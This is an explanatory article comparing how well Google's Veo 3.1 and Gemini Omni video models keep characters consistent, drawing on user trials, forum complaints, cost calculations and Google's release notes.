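When the feature reached the Gemini app in November, Google's example used characters from three images, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app gets a new way to guide photo-to-video generations*. This is harder than the dog story because the model has to keep several characters distinct.

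In its January post, quoted in PC Watch's *Googleの動画生成AIが縦型動画に対応。品質改善も* (2026), Google praised the sound, visual consistency and rich detail of the clip made from three photos. The post didn't describe the photos or give the prompt, so nobody can use it to repeat the demonstration.

The collage at the top of Wong's announcement includes an astronaut on Mars, a raccoon working as a barista, a person in a hallway, a fantasy city and a close-up of coffee art. Inconsistencies would be hard to notice in most of these subjects, because few viewers could tell one raccoon from another and nobody knows what the fantasy city should look like from the other side. A grandmother with round glasses would be a stricter test, because people are very good at noticing changes in a human face.

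Google chose all of these clips except the dog story to advertise a product, so they show what Veo can do on a good attempt.

Google was more candid about the work behind *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, its animated short about a sleepless young woman called Ada, which previewed at the Sundance Film Festival the same month. In Google's *How animators and AI researchers made ‘Dear Upstairs Neighbors’*, the team explains that its designs were too specific for the existing tools, so researchers fine-tuned Veo, training it further on a few of the artists' own pictures.

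After that, Veo kept Ada's look well. It even kept her bun and the tuft of hair at the front visible in her outline whichever way she faced, a design rule that no solid model of her head could satisfy. But when the team directed her with text alone, her movements were random and often bizarre, so animators had to make rough versions of her performance by hand, which Veo then turned into finished pictures. Every final shot took more than one generation, and the team built tools to repair parts of a shot without remaking the rest.

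This shows that keeping a character's look and getting a good performance from her were separate problems, even for people with access to the model itself. It isn't a test of Ingredients to Video, though, and Google doesn't name the version of Veo.

### Trials after the update

Toback (2026), in *Veo 3.1 Update*, came close to a proper before-and-after test. In February, he gave Veo 3.1 the same prompt he had given Veo 3 the previous summer. The prompt describes Jeb, a gaunt 17-year-old soldier in the American Civil War, who speaks a line, pauses, and turns to the camera to speak another.

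Toback preferred the older clip. The new one had slightly crisper sound, but it was so sharp that it looked like a soap opera, although the prompt asked for a "cinematic" shot. This is one person's opinion of one scene, and the prompt had no reference images, so the comparison can't show whether Jeb's face would have stayed the same in another clip. It does suggest that people don't always prefer a sharper picture.

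Other users couldn't get the model to work in January. One of them made stories by giving Veo the last frame of each clip as the reference image for the next. In *Is there any change in veo3.1 reference image size?*, this user reported that the Gemini API had begun to reject images of about 1 MB, a size that had worked hours earlier. A 20 KB image still worked, and others had no trouble with the same model on Vertex AI. The fault later disappeared without explanation.

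The most serious complaint comes from a later thread, *Major Identity Drift and Character Consistency Failure in Video-to-Video Generation*. The user Efe_Simsek wanted to add a man called Kadir to a shot of an empty coastal walkway in Flow. The user first saved a character profile with a clear portrait and a written description, then tried attaching full-body and profile pictures directly. In 20 to 30 attempts, every clip showed a stranger, though sometimes the clothes were the right colour.

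Adding a person to existing footage is a different task from making a new clip, and the model may not have been Veo. One reply blamed Gemini Omni Flash. Another described similar trouble with "both Lite and normal Veo", where a clip began on a photo and the main character's face soon changed. This is identity drift in the usual sense, but the photo was used as a first frame rather than a reference image.

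Some creators showed finished work without explaining how they made it. Shiri, in *[Showcase & Collaboration] Using Veo 3.1 for an Independent Play*, shared a trailer in January for a play about people and AI, and asked Google about free generation credits in the same post.

Several articles about the update are reasonable as news but describe no trial, so they add no evidence to Google's announcement. PetaPixel's *Google Veo 3.1 Updates Promise Even More Realistic AI-Generated Video* attributes the improvements to Google and uses Google's images. No Film School's *Google Announces That Its Veo Generative AI Model Has Gotten an Expressive* itself states that Veo "is getting much better with its identity consistency", but it describes no test and also calls consistency one of the main obstacles to wider use. TestingCatalog mentions positive "early user feedback" but names no user.

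### October and January side by side

| | Before the update | From January 2026 | Why the pair isn't fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness | Frank stays recognisable through Dumoulin's film | Strangers replace Kadir in 20 to 30 attempts | Kadir's clips started from existing footage, perhaps with another model |
| Expression | Frank acts and speaks in a dialogue comedy | Ada gives a lively performance | Animators supplied Ada's movements |
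| Objects | Dental tools appear from nowhere and teeth change shape | Google shows a close-up of coffee art | A user reported the failures, while Google chose the success |
| Background | The dog visits three rooms, once each | Google shows a fantasy city | Neither example returns to the same place |
| Several characters | Google combines characters from three images | No matching example | There is nothing to compare |
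| Short prompts | The dog types in a beanbag, from a 22-word prompt | Google promises better results "with less prompting" | The January side is a promise, not a clip |

We can't conclude from the first row alone that the update made faces worse, or from the third alone that it fixed objects.

The promise about short prompts wasn't new either. Droid Life (2025) quotes Google's claim from November that reference images were already "eliminating the need for long, complicated prompts". That claim was probably overstated, since the January update still had room to improve on it.

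The two videos with the most similar subjects are both about Remy the dog, and both predate the update. The same author made both. The earlier one, made with Veo 3 in August 2025 and described in *How to use Gemini Image for Veo character consistency*, used a starting frame for each scene. The later one used separate pictures of the dog and the room. The author considered the final videos similar. The model, the method and the costumes all changed between them, so even this pair can't show what caused any difference.

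### Habits that creators found useful

**Showing the character from more than one distance can help.** Dumoulin's close-up and full-body picture give the model a detailed face and a complete outfit. This habit has the best support of those listed here, because research on other systems also found that more views of a subject tended to improve consistency. An object whose back differs from its front, like Piyush's, needs a picture of each side for the same reason.

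**A plain background may help.** Remy's reference image shows the dog on white so that Veo would take the dog and the costume from that image and the room from another. This makes sense because video models sometimes copy a reference image's background into the clip. But there was no test of the same dog on a busy background, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

*Working With Veo 3* (Toback, 2025) recommended repeating the character's description in every text prompt and changing only the part about the scene, because the model retains nothing from earlier requests. The dental user did the opposite when there was a picture, and asked Gemini to write short prompts that described only the movement. When the results were poor, the user asked on Google's forum whether this was the mistake. A reply asked to see the full instructions but didn't answer the question.

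The right answer probably depends on the kind of picture. A first frame already shows where everything is, so a prompt about movement may be enough. With reference images, the prompt also has to link the pictures, as in the lagoon example, so repeating a short, fixed description is safer. The only drawback is a longer prompt.

**The sharpness and shape of the source picture can affect the video.** Google Cloud's *Best practices for generating videos* recommends sharp, clear source images for animating a picture, because the model takes the character's details and the lighting from them. In February, NijatSafar complained on Adobe's forum that Veo 3.1 had cropped a square picture to 9:16 without warning and cut off important parts. An Adobe employee replied that this was expected, since the model makes only 9:16 and 16:9 video. Leaving empty space around the character is an easy precaution.

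**Two experienced users chose the picture and the sound separately.** Dumoulin ended up combining the best-looking take with the cleanest voice from another. Steffin Flickinger, who won a Veo 3.1 competition run by the AI platform Fal, sometimes did the same, according to ndurner. Flickinger also used a voice changer from the audio company ElevenLabs when a character's voice varied too much. The two arrived at this method independently, and it solves voice problems that reference images can't, because images contain no sound.

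To keep characters consistent, Flickinger relied on Nano Banana, "patient manual photo editing" and starting frames, often with end frames. So a prize-winning Veo film may owe its consistent characters to work on still images, without using Ingredients to Video.

### How choosing the best takes misleads

People publish the takes they like. If each take has a chance p of being good, the chance of getting at least one good take from n attempts is:

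1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table compares two imaginary versions of a model. One gives a good clip 30% of the time and the other 60%.

| Takes | Weaker version: at least one good clip | Better version: at least one good clip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 66% | 94% |
| 5 | 83% | 99% |
| 10 | 97% | Over 99.9% |

The better version is twice as reliable, needing about 1.7 attempts per good clip instead of 3.3, which would be a large improvement for anyone paying for clips. But a creator who makes ten takes of each shot will nearly always get a good one from either version. Most creators don't report how many attempts they made, so there is little sign of the difference in the clips they post.

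Cost makes showcase films even less representative of ordinary use. Ten takes of each shot in a 75-shot film would cost $2,400 at the Gemini API's standard price. *We're introducing Flow Sessions and our first filmmaker in residence* (Doyle, 2025) announced Google's programme, which gives selected filmmakers mentoring and unlimited access to Flow, so they can keep trying until a shot works. Their films may be excellent, but someone on a monthly allowance shouldn't expect the same results.

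Payment can also affect what people say about a tool. Google and Microsoft were paying some creators $400,000 to $600,000 each for campaigns lasting several months, according to CNBC reporting cited in *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000* (Shibu, 2026). The deals cover AI tools in general, and there is no sign that Dumoulin or Flickinger had one. Still, an enthusiastic video from a creator with a large audience is weak evidence unless the creator says who paid for it.

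Complaints have the opposite bias, because people rarely post on a support forum when things go well. A complaint is more useful when it includes the number of attempts. If Efe_Simsek's setup had produced the right face in 14% of clips, a run of 20 failures would happen only about 5% of the time. The true rate for that scene was therefore probably lower than 14%, a more precise estimate than any of the successful examples allows.

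## When is Gemini Omni the better choice for a consistent character?

Gemini Omni is now the better choice for most new projects with a recurring character. It takes more reference images than Veo 3.1, costs much less, and lets users correct a clip instead of remaking it. There is still no good independent test of which model keeps a face more consistent.

### From Omni Flash to Omni 1.2

Google introduced Gemini Omni on 19 May 2026 as a model that can generate and edit video from nearly any input, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI agents and video generation* (2026). The first version, Gemini Omni Flash, combines text, pictures, sound and video, and users can edit a finished clip by describing the change they want.

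Curious Refuge's review *Google Omni* says Gemini Omni is "not Veo 4" but a different kind of tool. *Gemini Omni Flash*, a help page from the video platform Artlist, describes the model as the replacement for Veo but also as "first-and-foremost a video editor".

Developers got a preview of Gemini Omni on 30 June that made clips of 3 to 10 seconds at 720p. Google Cloud listed audio references, video references, last frames, scene extension and higher resolutions as coming soon. Omni 1.1 Flash added all of these except audio references on 27 August. Omni 1.2 Flash followed on 5 November with longer clips, a lower price and, according to Nangia (2026) in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, "stronger consistency".

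| | Veo 3.1 | Omni 1.1 Flash | Omni 1.2 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference images in the Gemini API | 3 | 6 in Google's example | 6 |
| Clip length with reference images | 8 seconds | Up to 10 seconds | 3 to 15 seconds |
| Longest scene made by extension | 148 seconds | 40 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Largest size | 4K, very probably upscaled | 4K, upscaled | 4K, upscaled |
| Price per second at 720p | $0.40 | $0.10 | $0.07 |
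| Price per second at 4K | $0.60 | About $0.30 | $0.21 |

Since 3 December, the Gemini API has redirected requests for version 1.1 to version 1.2, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies Google's notes. The details below on references and editing come from Google's guide to 1.1, so some may differ in 1.2.

### More pictures, and a way to point at each one

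Six reference images are enough for a close-up, a side view and a full-length picture of the grandmother, plus one each of her kitchen, the bus driver and the letter. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* lists a higher limit for the preview of version 1.1, at ten images per prompt.

More pictures also give a model more to mix up. A Veo prompt can't refer to a particular picture, so it has to describe each one. In Omni, the user can write a picture's numbered tag in the prompt, next to the person or thing it shows, as Google's *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash* explains. In one example, three people appear one after another in a 10-second fashion sequence, each holding a different object, and each person and object has its own tagged image.

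Tags can also specify how each image is used. One image can set the visual style while another shows the character. An image can also be the first frame while others serve as references, a combination Veo doesn't allow. For example, a clip can open on the grandmother's back while a reference image shows the model her face.

Version 1.1 added video references of up to three seconds each, or 72 frames at 24 frames a second. If the grandmother turns her head in the clip, the model gets her profile and many angles in between, which it would otherwise have to generate without a reference. A user can film a real adult with a phone, or cut three seconds from a good generated clip.

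It's less clear how many video references to use, but one per request is the safer choice. The guide allows up to three, but it also warns that using several videos together isn't supported and may make the results worse. But Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* shows a request with three videos of dancers, whose moves Omni transfers to a cartoon dog, octopus and bear.

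Veo permits only adults in requests with reference images. Google bars users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain from uploading images of children to Omni, which implies that it accepts them elsewhere. A film that also includes a grandchild may therefore be possible only with Omni. Google also blocks uploads that show certain recognisable people.

### Keeping the voice

Creators who used Veo 3.1 complained that a character's voice changed from clip to clip, which reference images can't fix. Omni can help, but only in some products.

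Users of Google's consumer apps can make an avatar with their own face and voice. To create one, they must record themselves speaking a series of numbers, according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*. This is useful for people who present their own videos. For an invented character, such as a grandmother, the custom voices in Flow are more promising. WaveSpeed's *what is omni flash* (2026), a vendor's summary of Flow's help pages, lists them as available only with Omni.

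Developers have fewer options. The API guide rules out audio references and voice editing, and Omni ignores the sound in a video reference. PhoneArena's *Google's newest AI model lets you edit video* reported in May that Omni supported voice references at launch, and Google's overview of its video models still advertises audio input, but the API guide is more detailed.

The best remaining way to keep the same voice through the API is to extend a clip that Omni has generated. The model uses up to 10 seconds of the earlier video, including its sound, and can add new speech. It can't add dialogue to an uploaded video where someone is already talking.

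### Fixing the button without losing the face

Suppose a clip is perfect except that the brown button has turned green. With Veo, the user has to send the request again and may get a different face, a different kitchen or another green button. With Omni, the user can ask for a brown button and add "Keep everything else the same", a phrase Google recommends. Google also advises keeping these requests short, because long descriptions can cause unwanted changes.

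In the API, each edit refers to the previous request, so the developer doesn't have to upload the clip again. This works only if Google stores the clip, and a developer who turns storage off for speed can't edit this way. Each edit produces a complete new video. Correcting a 10-second clip costs about 70 cents at the price of version 1.2, and the grandmother's face could change each time, so it makes sense to check it after every edit.

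Omni can also edit uploaded videos. According to the guide, uploads can be up to 10 seconds long, which is enough for any ordinary Veo clip made with reference images. Someone with a nearly finished Veo film could repair the bad clips in Omni. Google doesn't offer editing of uploaded videos in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or Britain, where users can edit only clips that Omni made.

### Fewer clips for less money

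A one-minute film needs eight clips from Veo but only four 15-second clips from Omni 1.2. This leaves fewer chances for separate clips to disagree. For the cardigan's unseen pocket, the chance that all the clips agree rises from 1 in 128 to

(1/2)³ = 1 in 8.

A 15-second clip helps only if the character looks the same throughout. A longer clip gives her face more time to drift, and one bad moment spoils more footage.

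By default, Omni tries to divide a clip into several shots, which may help with consistency because the model generates them together. A user who wants a single shot has to ask for it. The prompt can also set the timing, for example the kitchen for the first five seconds and then the bus stop.

Omni Flash cost $0.10 a second when it reached developers. Google's Logan Kilpatrick, whom eesel AI's *Gemini Omni Flash pricing* quotes, noted that this was the same as Veo 3.1 Fast. Version 1.2 is 30% cheaper. ADSLZone's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash ya está disponible para todos* (2026) gives the new price as $0.07 a second at 720p. Google charges by the token, and a second of 720p video uses 5,792 tokens at $12 per million:

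5,792 × $12 / 1,000,000 = $0.0695.

With three takes of each clip, the one-minute film uses 4 × 3 × 15 = 180 seconds of video and costs about $12.50, plus a little for the prompts and pictures. The same film costs $76.80 with standard Veo 3.1 and $19.20 with Veo 3.1 Fast.

TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) lists the other sizes at $0.023 a second for 360p, $0.104 for 1080p and $0.209 for 4K. At 4K, the film would cost about $38 with Omni and $115 with standard Veo. The 360p size is for drafts. A 15-second draft costs about 35 cents and is enough to test a prompt, but a small face will have too few pixels to judge.

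### Google's advice on choosing a model

Google tells developers to use Omni Flash as their default for video. Google's *Video generation in the Gemini API* lists character consistency among the reasons, along with conversational editing and the ability to combine several kinds of input. It recommends Veo 3.1 for scene extension, last-frame control, and existing systems that depend on it.

Two of those three exceptions are out of date. Omni 1.1 gained scene extension and last frames four weeks before 24 September, when Google was still giving this advice.

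Veo can still make a much longer continuous scene than Omni 1.2 (148 seconds versus 30). Omni's limit fell from 40 seconds with the new version, although single clips became longer. But Veo continues from only the last second of a clip, which may not show the grandmother's face. Omni 1.1 uses the last 10 seconds and also accepts reference images during an extension, which can show her face again or introduce someone new.

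For a scene of up to 30 seconds, Omni is therefore the better tool for extension too. Veo makes more sense for a scene like a two-minute walk along a beach, where the character is small or mostly seen from behind.

### Does Omni keep a face better?

Google says Omni is better at keeping characters consistent, but there is little independent evidence for this. *google pairs nano banana update with video api*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that Omni Flash ranked first for video generation and second for editing on Video Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of videos. This put Omni ahead of every listed version of Veo for generation, but the ranking, like Google's own preference test of Veo, has no separate score for character consistency.

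The least flattering review is *Is Google I/O's Biggest Winner Not Google?*, a condensed version on BestHub of a piece by Machine Heart, a Chinese AI news site. It found the first Omni Flash modestly better than Veo 3.1, but behind competing models in consistency, fast-moving scenes and the detail of long shots. The grandmother's face is smallest in a long shot, so this weakness would affect the bus stop scene more than the kitchen scene.

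Zhang and colleagues remark that Omni did better than Veo 3.1 with several Asian faces, but they give no numbers. This is the only published comparison of the two models that specifically concerns faces. However, Omni may have been the model that kept generating strangers instead of Kadir.

All of this concerns versions older than 1.2. In a statement that Oberoi quotes, Google promises that 1.2 will have "less visual drift or morphing" and keep characters the same from shot to shot. The word "less" suggests that Google had seen drift in version 1.1 and hadn't eliminated it. TrustList looked for an independent test of 1.2 and found none.

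Someone planning a long project can compare the two models for about $30. Eight scenes of 8 seconds each cost $25.60 with standard Veo and about $4.50 with Omni 1.2. Giving both models the same three reference images would show which one follows them better. A second Omni batch with six images would show what the extra images add.

### Where Veo 3.1 is still available

Google Cloud is now the main place to use Veo 3.1 with reference images. It lists the retirement date of both the standard and Fast models as "May 4, 2027 or later", so they should work for at least another five months. It offers them from only one location, in the central United States, which may rule them out for companies that must keep their data in Europe.

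Veo is disappearing from the other products:

- **Gemini API:** The Veo 3.1 preview models were reportedly due to shut down on 22 October. In June, Google had sent developers who used Veo 2 and Veo 3 either to those previews or to Google Cloud. If the October date held, anyone who chose the previews had to move again within four months.
- **Gemini app:** Google tells users that Omni "will replace Veo" there.
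- **Flow:** Google planned to keep only Veo 3.1 Lite after 5 December, and Lite probably doesn't accept reference images there.

Omni 1.2 is available in all of these, but 15-second clips in the Gemini app initially require an Ultra subscription. Oberoi says people without a subscription can try the model in Flow and Google Vids.

The strongest reason to stay with Veo is that a series is already under way. A new model may render the grandmother differently from the same reference images, and viewers who have watched five episodes may notice the change in the sixth. Google Cloud also offers a Veo version with a fixed name, dated November 2025, while developers who started a series with Omni 1.1 had four weeks' notice before their requests went to 1.2. A Veo series that will run past May 2027 still needs a plan for switching models, and it is safest to test Omni while both models can still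 make the same scene.
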